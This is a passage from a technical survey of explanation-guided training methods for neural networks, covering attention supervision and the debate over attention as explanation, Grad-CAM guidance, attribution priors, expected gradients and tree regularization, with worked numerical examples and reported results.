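**Contextual decomposition**, which Murdoch and colleagues introduced in 2018, doesn't use gradients. It splits each layer's output into the part that comes from a chosen group of features and the part that comes from everything else, and carries both forward to the final score. *Interpretations are Useful* (2019) builds an explanation loss on these scores. This loss has the advantage of being able to penalise interactions between features as well as the features themselves. In the phrase "not bad", for instance, the effect of the two words together differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes how practitioners can supply the desired scores for each data point. Because the explanation contains no gradient, ordinary backpropagation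 is enough to correct it. But each group of features needs its own forward computation, so the method suits a few chosen words or regions better than a complete heat map.

**B-cos networks** build the explanation into the model. For each input $x$, the layers together are equivalent to multiplying the input by a single matrix $W(x)$, and each pixel's contribution is its value times the matching entry of the matrix. The maps are detailed, and Rao and colleagues found them easier to guide at the pixel level than the other attributions they tried. But the method requires a special architecture, and computing the maps also takes a backward pass through the whole network.

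Some of this computation can be avoided. When Rao and colleagues applied the loss at a middle layer of a B-cos network instead of at the input, training ran 1.7 times as fast and the pixel-level maps improved by about as much. Images with objects from several labelled classes also require more computation, because each class needs its own map and backward pass. The researchers used one randomly chosen class per image at each step, which was still enough to guide the model.

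## How is attention supervised, and does attention count as an explanation?

Attention supervision trains a model's attention weights to match the words or regions that people marked. The model already computes these weights to mix information from different parts of the input, whereas a gradient-based explanation takes an extra backward pass. Many papers on images also use "attention" for a Grad-CAM map, which plays no part in the prediction.

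### From scores to weights

Take the four-word review "a truly dreadful film". A network turns each word into a vector $h_i$ and gives each vector a score $s_i$. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials are 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the weights are about 0.08, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.61. The network classifies the review from the weighted sum of the word vectors, $\sum_i a_i h_i$. Here 61% of the weight falls on "film", a word that doesn't indicate whether the review is good or bad.

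### Turning a rationale into a target

Suppose an annotator marks "truly" and "dreadful" as the reason for a negative label. The mask is (0, 1, 1, 0), but attention weights must sum to 1. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) therefore divides the mask by the number of marked words to get the target $d = (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0)$.

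One way to compare the weights with the target is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same:

$$\mathrm{KL}(d \,\|\, a) = \sum_i d_i \log\frac{d_i}{a_i} = 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.083} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.225} \approx 0.90 + 0.40 = 1.30$$

The words "a" and "film" have a target of zero, so they add nothing to the sum. The loss still penalises the weight on "film", because that weight leaves less for the marked words.

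Cross-entropy, $-\sum_i d_i \log a_i$, is 1.99 here. It exceeds the KL divergence by 0.69, an amount that depends only on the target, so the two losses train the model in the same way. The slope of either loss with respect to each score is $a_i - d_i$, or 0.08, −0.42, −0.28 and 0.61. Subtracting these slopes from the scores changes the weights to about 0.09, 0.15, 0.36 and 0.40, and the KL divergence falls to 0.77. Real training has to change the scores indirectly, by adjusting the parameters that produce them.

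The third common loss is the squared error, $\sum_i (a_i - d_i)^2$, which is 0.63 in the example. Its slope with respect to each score contains $a_i$ as a factor, so if a marked word has a weight near zero, the squared error hardly raises its score, while cross-entropy still raises it strongly. Despite this drawback, Stacey and colleagues got better results with the squared error than with KL divergence.

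Annotators often disagree about which words matter. For *HateXplain* (2020), three annotators labelled each of about 20,000 social media posts and marked the words that supported their label. The researchers averaged the three sets of marks and applied a softmax to get the attention target. If all three annotators mark the same two words in a 20-word post, a plain softmax gives those words only 23% of the target and spreads the rest over the other 18. Dividing the averages by a temperature of 0.2 before the softmax raises the two words' share to 94%. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022) also tried counting only the words that all three annotators marked, and counting every word that at least one of them marked.

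A graded target can keep some of the disagreement that a majority vote discards. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, compared the two on these posts. With graded targets and a KL loss, the model ranked the marked words higher (its score on a ranking measure rose from 0.753 to 0.798), but its accuracy on the majority labels fell from 69.6% to 68.4%. The labels and the loss also changed, so the difference may not come from the rationales alone.

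### Why attention was convenient

The model computes its attention weights during the forward pass, so the explanation is ready as soon as the prediction is. The explanation contains no gradient, so training on it needs no second backward pass or second derivatives. For text, the weights also have the same form as a rationale, with one number per word.

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word counted for or against a class. A simple text classifier also has only one set of attention weights per input, whereas Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each class. Models without an attention mechanism have no attention weights to supervise.

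### Which layer and which heads

A small recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time, may have a single attention layer. Transformers have many. The standard version of BERT, a transformer language model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it computes 144 sets of weights. Each set is a table that shows, for every word, how much information it takes from every other word. In one head, the score of word $i$ is

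$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $q$ is a vector for the word that receives information, $k_i$ is a vector for the word that supplies it, and $d_k$ is their length. BERT also places a special marker at the start of the text and makes its classification from the marker's final vector. Most methods supervise the marker's row of the table, since it shows which words feed directly into that vector.

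*HateXplain* supervised the last layer, tuned the number of supervised heads (1, 6 or 12) and averaged the cross-entropy over those heads. Stacey and colleagues also found that the last layer worked best. They supervised each of its heads alone, ranked them by the resulting accuracy and kept the top three. Heads can serve different functions, and training all 12 towards one target may interfere with this. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, chose head 7 of layer 8, but their results barely changed across layers 6 to 11 or between heads.

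Training can average the heads before or after computing the loss, and the choice matters. If one head puts all its weight on "truly" and another puts all its weight on "dreadful", their average matches the target exactly, so a loss on the average is zero. A loss on each head would penalise both. Stacey and colleagues tested a version of each approach on their task. Supervising three separate heads raised accuracy by 0.40 percentage points, and supervising the average of all heads, as Pruthi and colleagues had proposed in 2020, raised it by 0.22.

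Some methods avoid the choice by creating new weights. *X-MuTeST* (2026) takes the dot product of each word's vector with the marker's vector, applies a softmax and compares the result with the rationale. Stacey and colleagues also tried a new attention layer on top of BERT, which worked slightly less well than supervising existing heads.

The same questions apply to vision transformers. They cut an image into square patches and process them much as BERT processes words, so the annotation mask has to be reduced to one value per patch. *Attention Branch Network* (Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network with only one attention map to supervise. The network uses this map to weight its internal features before classifying the image. In *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map* (2019), people edited these maps by hand, and the researchers fine-tuned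 the network to reproduce the edited versions.

### The case against attention as explanation

Treating attention as an explanation assumes that the model relied on the words with high attention weights. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this assumption on text classification, question answering and language inference. The paper uses "attention" to mean attention weights, and most of the models it tested were recurrent networks with one attention layer.

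They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and the change in the output when the word is left out. They reasoned that if attention explains the prediction, the measures should rank the words in a similar order. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average $\tau$ between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49, depending on the dataset and class. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.79.

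The gap between the two models suggests that the cause is the way a recurrent network mixes information between words before it applies attention. In "a truly dreadful film", the vector at the position of "film" may already encode that the film was dreadful. A weight of 0.61 on that vector would then be reasonable, but it would not mean that the word "film" mattered.

Jain and Wallace then kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each input. The output often hardly changed, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", and shuffling them changed the output probability by a median of 0.006.

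Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many inputs, they found weights almost as far from the originals as possible. The film review, for instance, got the same prediction when the weight moved from "waste" to "was". A heat map of either set would look like an explanation, and the output gives no reason to prefer one over the other. There were exceptions, such as hospital records of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis.

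The paper acknowledges that gradients are not a ground truth, so a low correlation with them does not prove that attention is the measure at fault. It also acknowledges that the model's own attention mechanism may be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation test convincing but disputed the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each input without changing the parameters that normally compute them. The average film review in the data has 179 words, which the model reduces to one number. With that much freedom, one would expect some other weights to give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

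They first checked whether the models needed attention. On two sets of news texts, making all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 the best possible) by less than 0.01. Shuffling the weights of such a model reveals little, because they barely affect its performance. On the diabetes records, by contrast, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706.

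Next, they trained a complete adversarial model whose own parameters had to produce the alternative weights for every input. Its loss rewarded predictions close to the original model's and attention far from it:

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(a_a \,\|\, a_b)$$

Here $\hat y_a$ and $\hat y_b$ are the predictions of the adversarial and original models, $a_a$ and $a_b$ are their attention weights, and TVD (total variation distance) measures how far apart the predictions are. Training an adversarial model was harder than choosing weights for each input separately, but it was often possible. On the film reviews, one adversary scored 0.905, about the same as the original model's 0.902. The average divergence between their attention weights was 0.615, on a measure that cannot exceed 0.69.

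Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the adversary's weights were as informative as the original ones. They used each set of weights to guide a simple model that processed every word without information from its neighbours. The table gives the model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
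| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, so they at least partly reflected which words carry information. The adversary's weights were far worse on three of the four. A likely reason is that the adversary moved the relevant information into the vectors of other words, which a recurrent network can do and the simple model cannot.

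Despite their titles, the two papers agree that attention weights can be plausible and can identify useful words, but that a heat map of them does not reliably show what a model used for a particular prediction. Later work gave more reasons for caution. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found that multiplying attention by its gradient ranks words more faithfully than attention alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) recounts that Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers wanted attention to be faithful at all when other attribution methods already existed.

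Newer language models show a similar problem. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied cases where a model was told not to use a word it was otherwise very likely to produce. The average attention on the words "do not" was 0.006 whether the model complied or failed. The paper describes attention as a routing signal, which shows where information can flow but not whether the model uses it.

### What this means for training on attention

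Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary is a form of attention supervision with a deliberately unhelpful target. The loss moved the weights almost as far as they could go, and the model's accuracy stayed the same. Training towards a human rationale could go wrong in the same way, because a guided model might put all its attention weight on "dreadful" while the vector at that position carries information from a shortcut elsewhere in the text. A low attention loss therefore does not by itself show that the model now relies on different words.

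Supervising attention can still change a model's behaviour, because the model uses the attention weights to make its predictions. Jain and Wallace themselves called tying attention to human rationales potentially promising. The clearest evidence comes from Stacey and colleagues, who supervised BERT's attention weights on about 550,000 pairs of sentences. The model had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Models often take a shortcut on this task and guess from the second sentence alone.

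Averaged over 25 training runs, accuracy rose from 89.77% to 90.17% on the ordinary test set. It rose by 0.79 points on a harder set of pairs that a model given only the second sentence had misclassified, and by 1.59 points on pairs designed to defeat simple rules about sentence structure. It fell by 0.40 points on another difficult test set, but this drop was not statistically significant. When the researchers shuffled the targets among the words of each sentence, accuracy dropped to 89.50%, below the unguided model's. The benefit therefore came from the words people had chosen, not merely from the extra loss.

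Attention changed much more than accuracy. The first sentence and the marker after it received 22.9% of the final layer's attention in the unguided model and 50.9% when all 12 heads were supervised. This shift fits the larger gain on the harder pairs, which the model can't solve from the second sentence alone.

Eilertsen and colleagues also supervised attention weights, using the hate speech posts from HateXplain. Agreement with the rationales, based on passages with an IoU above 0.5, was 0.539, about four times the 0.130 for an ordinary BERT model's attention. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 69.0% for BERT. The faithfulness results were mixed and showed no comparable gain. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, meaning that the highlighted words alone made the model slightly more confident than the full post did. But comprehensiveness fell from 0.447 to 0.417, meaning that deleting those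 words affected the prediction a little less than it did with ordinary BERT.

### CAMAL: supervising Grad-CAM with segmentation masks

A recent image method, *CAMAL*, shows a similar gap between explanations and accuracy. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) call it attention supervision, but by "attention" they mean a Grad-CAM map, even in the vision transformers they tested. The dispute over attention weights therefore doesn't apply to it directly.

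CAMAL uses segmentation masks, which closely outline an object and are now included in many image datasets. It computes the average value of the map inside the mask, $\alpha$, and outside it, $\beta$, and adds $\beta - \alpha$ to the loss. For a four-cell map with values of 1 and 0.5 on the object and 0.25 and 0.75 off it, $\alpha$ is 0.75, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the added term is −0.25. The term is −0.5 for a map that covers one cell of the object and nothing else, and −1 for one that covers the whole object, so minimizing it encourages the model to use the entire object.

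Because the maps are gradient-based, training needs an extra backward pass. Hundal and colleagues add up the class scores of the whole batch and differentiate the sum once, so a batch of 32 images needs one extra pass instead of 32. Each image gets the same gradients as it would alone, as long as the images do not affect one another's scores. Training time rose by 0.2% to 73%, depending on the network and the dataset.

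The researchers trained six networks on three datasets: breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. Without guidance, the overlap between the maps and the masks, measured by IoU, was 2% to 14%. With CAMAL, it was 34% to 44% on the ultrasound scans and 67% to 81% on the other two datasets.

The CAMAL paper tested faithfulness by blacking out pixels in each map's order of importance and tracking the network's confidence. The area under this curve was 13.6% lower with CAMAL than without guidance, so confidence fell faster. When the test started from a black image and restored the most important pixels first, the area was 6.4% higher. The paper's headline figure, a gain of over 35%, comes from a comparison with networks guided by maps from CLIP. Part of the gain over unguided networks may come from the shape of the maps. A CAMAL map covers the whole object, so removing its top pixels removes the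 whole animal or flower, which could reduce an unguided network's confidence too.

Networks trained with CAMAL were more accurate than unguided ones in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. The median gain was about two percentage points, and the two largest, both on the ultrasound scans, were about 12 points. But CAMAL was more accurate than CLIP guidance in only half of the combinations, even though its maps matched the objects far better. The CLIP-guided maps overlapped with the masks by at most 13%. Hundal and colleagues also applied CAMAL to agents learning to play four scenarios based on the video game *Doom*. The maps improved clearly, but the rise in game scores was not statistically significant. They conclude that CAMAL may benefit the quality of the attention more than task performance.

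### Hybrid guidance of chest X-ray models

Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025) supervised attention weights in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*. Their model takes an X-ray and the names of four conditions: atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation and effusion. For each name, the network's decoder computes attention weights over the patches of the image. This gives each condition its own attention map, whereas a simple text classifier has no separate map for each class.

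Training adds two terms to the prediction loss. The first compares each map $A_i$ with a radiologist-verified mask $M_i$:

$$L_{\text{human}} = 1 - \frac{2\,|A_i \odot M_i|}{|A_i| + |M_i| + w\,N_{\text{FP}}}$$

where $N_{\text{FP}}$ counts the false positives, meaning highlighted cells outside the mask, and $w$ sets the penalty for them. The second term needs no annotations. It averages the similarity between the maps of each pair of conditions, so reducing it pushes the model to look in different places for different diseases.

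The data came from 3,578 patients, 553 of whom were in the test set. The table shows averages over five training runs, as percentages. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, and MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures classification quality while accounting for unequal class sizes.

| Terms added to the prediction loss | AUC | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 57.5 |
| Human masks | 88.4 | 56.3 |
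| Separation of the maps | 89.3 | 56.5 |
| Both | 89.3 | 58.3 |

The separation term alone had the same AUC as the full method, so adding the masks did not improve AUC. The masks may have improved MCC, but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs, which was up to 2.5 points. In slides on the same work, Shu and colleagues report that the full method detected 69.7% of atelectasis cases, compared with 63.8% for the unguided model.

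The evidence that the maps improved is weaker. It consists of example images in which the guided model highlights fewer wrong areas, with no measure of overlap across the test set. The separation term may also be a drawback when effusion and atelectasis occur together, as they often do in the lower part of a lung, because it penalises the model for showing them in the same place even though the correct maps would overlap.

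## How does global guidance work?

Global guidance corrects one description of how a model behaves across all its inputs. The description may be an average of attributions, a decision tree that imitates the model, the weights on its input features, or its response to one direction in its internal activations. Many of these methods' developers call them regularization or model correction. They count as global guidance to the extent that training changes a property of the whole model rather than the explanation of each sample.

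### Averaging attributions over the data

The formula that Gao and colleagues give for global supervision compares average attributions with one target vector. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, also penalise averages, but they specify how the features should relate to one another instead of giving each one a target. Their training objective is

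$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta; X, y) + \lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta, X)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is a table of attributions with one row per sample and one column per feature. They call the penalty $\Omega$ an attribution prior. The name comes from Bayesian statistics, where adding a penalty amounts to stating in advance which models are more probable. Attribution priors can be local too. Erion and colleagues count the penalty of Ross and colleagues as the first one, and one of their own priors smooths the attribution map of each image separately.

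Their global priors use the mean absolute attribution of each feature,

$$\bar\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} |\phi_i^{\ell}|$$

where $\phi_i^\ell$ is the attribution of feature $i$ in sample $\ell$. Taking absolute values first prevents positive and negative attributions from cancelling.

One of these priors is for gene data. Biologists have databases showing which genes work together, and genes that do should probably matter to a similar degree. If $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between genes $i$ and $j$, the penalty is

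$$\Omega_{\text{graph}} = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2$$

A pair of genes with a link of 0.8 and mean attributions of 0.5 and 0.1 adds 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.128 to the penalty, while an unlinked pair adds nothing.

Erion and colleagues used this prior to predict how well 145 drugs would kill the cancer cells of 218 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They first trained an ordinary network, then fine-tuned it for five passes through the data, alternating between the prediction loss and the penalty. Over ten training runs, the guided networks predicted the response of new patients significantly better than the unguided ones (t = 3.59, p = 0.002). Neither five extra passes without the penalty nor a penalty based on a random graph made a significant difference, so the improvement seems to come from the biological knowledge.

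Erion and colleagues also checked whether the most important genes belonged to known biological pathways. They found 155 significant pathways for the guided network and two for the unguided one. This is weaker evidence, because the penalty directly rewards spreading importance among related genes. The researchers say they expected the result.

With this method, people supply a graph of the features instead of annotating samples. The graph has to be relevant to the task, and the attributions have to be averaged over suitable samples. Suppose a gene matters to only 1% of patients and has an attribution of 1 for each of them and 0 for everyone else. Its mean attribution is then 0.01. If training estimates the mean from random batches of 50 patients, about 60% of the batches will contain none of these patients and give a mean of zero. If these patients made up half the dataset, the gene's mean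 attribution would be 0.5 with the same model.

### Expected gradients

To compute the attributions, Erion and colleagues developed expected gradients, an extension of integrated gradients. Integrated gradients compare each input with a fixed baseline, and the choice of baseline can distort the result. If the baseline is a black image, for example, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero. Expected gradients instead average over baselines $x'$ drawn from the training data $D$:

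$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; t \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $t$ is a random position on the straight line from the baseline to the input.

In the earlier example, where the output levels off at 1, the attribution of $x = 2$ was 1 with a baseline of 0. With a baseline of 1, it is 0. If the data contain both baselines equally often, the expected gradient is the average of the two attributions, 0.5. This equals the output at $x = 2$, which is 1, minus the average output at the baselines, which is 0.5. The attributions of all features always add up to this difference, so they too depend on the samples chosen.

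An accurate estimate for one input requires many baselines, which takes a lot of computation. During training, Erion and colleagues drew only a few at each step and relied on the errors averaging out over many steps. One baseline per input was enough for their image models, and they used ten for the gene graph. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* reports a comparison with 32 baselines.

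In that 2021 paper, training an image network with 32 baselines took about 130 times as much computation and 3.46 times as much GPU memory as training with a faster attribution method.

### One target for every sample

A target that covers the whole task does not require an average. Liu and Avci's loss compares the attribution of each identity term with its target in one comment at a time. To see how this differs from a loss on the average, take a word with attribution $a^\ell$ in comment $\ell$, average attribution $\bar a$ and target $t$. Over $n$ comments, the mean squared error is

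$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell}(a^\ell - t)^2 = (\bar a - t)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_\ell (a^\ell - \bar a)^2$$

A loss on the average contains only the first term on the right. The per-comment loss also contains the second term, the variance, so it penalises the model for relying on the word more in some comments than in others.

This strictness made false positive rates nearly equal across identity terms. Liu and Avci tested their classifier on sentences built from templates, such as "I am" or "I hate" followed by an identity term. The gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate added up to 2.77 for the ordinary classifier and 0.01 for the guided one, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) rose from 0.885 to 0.952. The drawback is that the guided classifier also ignores identity terms used as insults.

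Replacing every identity term with the same placeholder eliminated the gaps, but it lowered the F1 score on the original comments from 0.728 to 0.607. The attribution loss raised the score to 0.752.

People often don't know how important each feature should be. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, therefore train a second network to work out the targets. People supply a table $M$ of facts about the features. For genes, these include whether a gene regulates other genes and how strongly it is connected to them. The second network turns each gene's facts into a predicted importance, and the list of all these predictions is $G(M)$. The two networks learn together by minimising

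$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x,y} L\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_x \lVert \Phi(\theta_f, x) - G(M) \rVert_1$$

This loss is a sum over $x$, so it also compares every sample separately with the shared target. Under the definitions used here, Weinberger and colleagues' method is local guidance with task-wide knowledge, like Liu and Avci's.

They tested it by using the activity of 12,326 genes in 1,742 samples to predict levels of amyloid-β, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. The mean squared error was 0.78 for an ordinary network and 0.67 for the guided one. In a second test, which predicted how 217 leukaemia patients responded to one drug, the errors were 0.938 and 0.786. The results varied considerably between the five splits of the data. In the Alzheimer's test, the standard errors were 0.15 and 0.13, both larger than the improvement.

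Since the second network learns its targets during training, it could just copy the importance the first network already gives each gene. Weinberger and colleagues checked whether the facts mattered by replacing them with random numbers. The error in the Alzheimer's test was then 0.82, slightly higher than without guidance. They also caution that a shared target may not make sense for images. A pixel can show a bird in one photograph and water in the next, whereas a column in a table of genes always stands for the same gene.

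### Penalising networks that no small tree can imitate

A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's breathing rate is above a certain value. If a small tree gives nearly the same answers as a neural network, people can use it as a global explanation of the network. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, train networks so that such a tree exists. They call this tree regularization, and measure how complex a network with parameters $W$ is as follows:

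1. Run the network on a set of $N$ inputs and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree to these predictions, not to the correct labels, and prune branches that don't help.
3. Count how many questions the tree asks about each input, and take the average.

The result is the average path length,

$$\Omega(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{PathLength}(\text{tree}, x_n)$$

If 60% of patients need one question and 40% need three, the average number of questions is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. Training multiplies this average by a weight $\lambda$ and adds the result to the prediction loss.

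Fitting a tree is not differentiable, so training cannot reduce the path length directly. Wu and colleagues solve this with a second, small network $\hat\Omega$ that takes all the parameters of the first as its input and estimates the path length. They fit real trees for $J$ versions of the parameters and train the estimator by minimising

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\Omega(W_j) - \hat\Omega(W_j, \xi)\big)^2 + \epsilon\lVert \xi \rVert_2^2$$

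where $\xi$ stands for the estimator's own parameters. The estimator is differentiable, so its gradient can push the main network towards shorter trees. It needs regular retraining because the main network keeps changing.

On an artificial task with sequential data, tree-regularized networks reached an AUC of about 0.9 with an average path length of 10. Networks with ordinary weight penalties required a path length of more than 25 to reach the same AUC. For intensive care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, tree regularization raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.1 when the path length was between 2 and 10.

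The trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the task. Agreement was lowest for predicting death in hospital, where the tree and the network disagreed on almost one patient in five, so the tree cannot faithfully explain the network's predictions for those patients.

People supply only a preference for simple trees and input features they can understand. Nobody specifies which features the tree should split on, so the tree can be simple and still unreasonable. The tree for death in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others who had it. A clinician noticed this, and the researchers began to consider whether the data lacked important variables. The penalty had not prevented the problem, although the tree helped reveal it. A penalty on path length could even favour a shortcut. In Waterbirds,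 for instance, a tree that tests only whether the background is water has a path length of 1.

### A separate tree for each region

A single small tree may be too simple for the whole task. Doctors, for example, may follow different rules for patients who have just had surgery. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) lets experts divide the inputs into regions and fits a tree to each. These explanations fall between local and global ones.

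Adding up the path lengths of the regions turned out to be a poor penalty. Path lengths of 1 and 9 have the same sum as 5 and 5, so training could make one region trivial and leave the other complicated. The researchers therefore penalised only the most complex region:

$$\Omega_{\text{regional}}(\theta) = \max_{r} \; \text{APL}\big(X_r, f(\cdot, \theta)\big)$$

where APL is the average path length and $X_r$ is the data in region $r$. This penalty is 9 in the first case and 5 in the second. It made training about nine times as long on some datasets, probably because two regions took turns being the most complex. Penalising a few of the most complex regions at once avoided this.

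In an artificial task with five regions and noisy labels, the network trained on 250 points. The table shows its accuracy on 5,000 test points.

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| One tree per region | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The regional trees were slightly longer, but the network was much more accurate. The task suited the method because the correct rule differed between regions. In practice, the experts have to choose regions where the correct rule differs.

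Both versions of tree regularization can be unstable. In the 2017 work, seven of ten runs on the artificial task produced trees with the same structure. But the 2019 work found that, with the original method, different starting points often led to different solutions and the estimator was very sensitive to its settings. One reason is that a slight change in the network can produce a quite different tree. Another is that the tree-fitting software made random choices, so the same network could get several path lengths. Fixing these choices reduced the estimator's mean squared error from 0.116 to 0.024.

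The extra computation also slows training. On intensive care data, a pass through the training set took 2.4 seconds with an ordinary penalty. Updating the estimator for a single tree took about 27 seconds, and updating five regional estimators took about 46. But updates are not needed on every pass. In a speech task in the 2017 work, updating once every 25 passes kept the average extra time below 4%.

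### Letting people edit the model

Tree regularization makes a global explanation simpler, but people cannot change what it contains. Other methods let them edit it directly. In a review of such methods, Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, describe EluciDebug, a program that Kulesza and colleagues built in 2015 for sorting emails. It uses a naïve Bayes classifier, which gives every word a fixed weight. For work and personal emails, the classifier computes

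$$\log\frac{P(\text{work} \mid \text{email})}{P(\text{personal} \mid \text{email})} = b + \sum_w n_w v_w$$

where $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ appears, $v_w$ is its weight and $b$ reflects how common each kind of email is. EluciDebug shows users which words matter and lets them change the weights. Suppose "baseball" has a weight of 0.5 because a few colleagues happened to discuss the game at work. A user who changes it to −1 shifts every email by 1.5 towards "personal" for each time the word appears. Labelling one email about baseball as personal would give much less control over the reason. According to Teso and colleagues, the program helped people understand the classifier and adapt it to their needs more quickly.

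Rule sets allow the same kind of correction. If a rule set for loan applications contains the rule "reject if income is low and the applicant lives in this district", an expert can delete the condition about the district. When the rules are the model, the change takes effect immediately for every applicant. When they only imitate a neural network, editing them doesn't change the network, which needs further training, for example on cases that contradict the old rule.

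The person editing has to understand the whole model well enough to predict the effects of a change, because a mistaken rule affects every case it covers, rather than one training image as a mistaken mask does. Teso and colleagues note that these methods usually assume the expert's corrections are good. They recommend making edits easy to undo and showing users what each one did. They also point out that explaining a model completely can overwhelm the user, a problem that becomes harder to solve as the rule set grows.

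### Penalising the weights on input features

The first-layer weights of a neural network determine how each feature enters the model. They are the same for every input, so they can serve as a rough global explanation. If all of a feature's weights are zero, the network cannot use that feature for any input.

The simplest penalty adds up the absolute values of these weights and is called an L1 penalty. The sparse group lasso also treats all the weights attached to one feature as a group. Applied to the first layer, it is

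$$\Omega = \sum_{i=1}^{p}\big(\lVert w_i \rVert_1 + \lVert w_i \rVert_2\big)$$

where $p$ is the number of features, $w_i$ is the list of weights attached to feature $i$, $\lVert w_i \rVert_1$ is the sum of their absolute values, and $\lVert w_i \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For weights of 3 and 4, these are 7 and 5. The slope of the second part has a length of 1 however small the group becomes, so it keeps pushing until the whole group reaches zero. A squared penalty would push less and less as the weights shrank.

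An L1 penalty on the network's weights can help when data are scarce. In Weinberger and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the error from 0.78 to 0.74 in the Alzheimer's test and from 0.938 to 0.838 in the leukaemia test. The only human input is the assumption that a few features are enough. If people know that a particular feature is invalid, they can penalise its weights alone, although the network may still recover the same information from correlated features.

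Erion and colleagues point out two problems with penalising weights. First, a small weight does not mean the feature has little effect. If the first layer multiplies a feature by 0.01 and the next layer multiplies the result by 100, the feature returns to its original value. Second, a model can have a lower L1 penalty and still use more features. A weight of 1 on one feature gives a penalty of 1, while a weight of 0.005 on each of 100 features gives a penalty of only 0.5.

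Their alternative is another attribution prior based on averages. It uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j|}{2p\sum_i \bar\phi_i}, \qquad \Omega_{\text{sparse}} = -2G$$

With four features, $G$ is 0 if all have the same mean attribution, 0.5 if two split all the attribution equally, and 0.75 if one has all of it. Training therefore favours models that concentrate importance in a few features.

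A penalty that makes the global explanation sparse can produce a different model from one that makes each local explanation sparse. Suppose a network relies only on age for half its patients and only on blood pressure for the rest. Each local explanation contains one feature, but the global average contains two. A global penalty would push the network to use the same feature for everyone, even if different patients have different risks.

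Erion and colleagues compared the penalties by training models on only 100 people to predict ten-year survival, and repeated the experiment with 200 random samples. The Gini prior gave a significantly higher AUC than L1 penalties and the sparse group lasso, whether these applied to the first layer or to all layers. It also produced sparser models, although sparsity was measured by the same Gini coefficient that the prior maximises.

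### Finding a direction for an unwanted property

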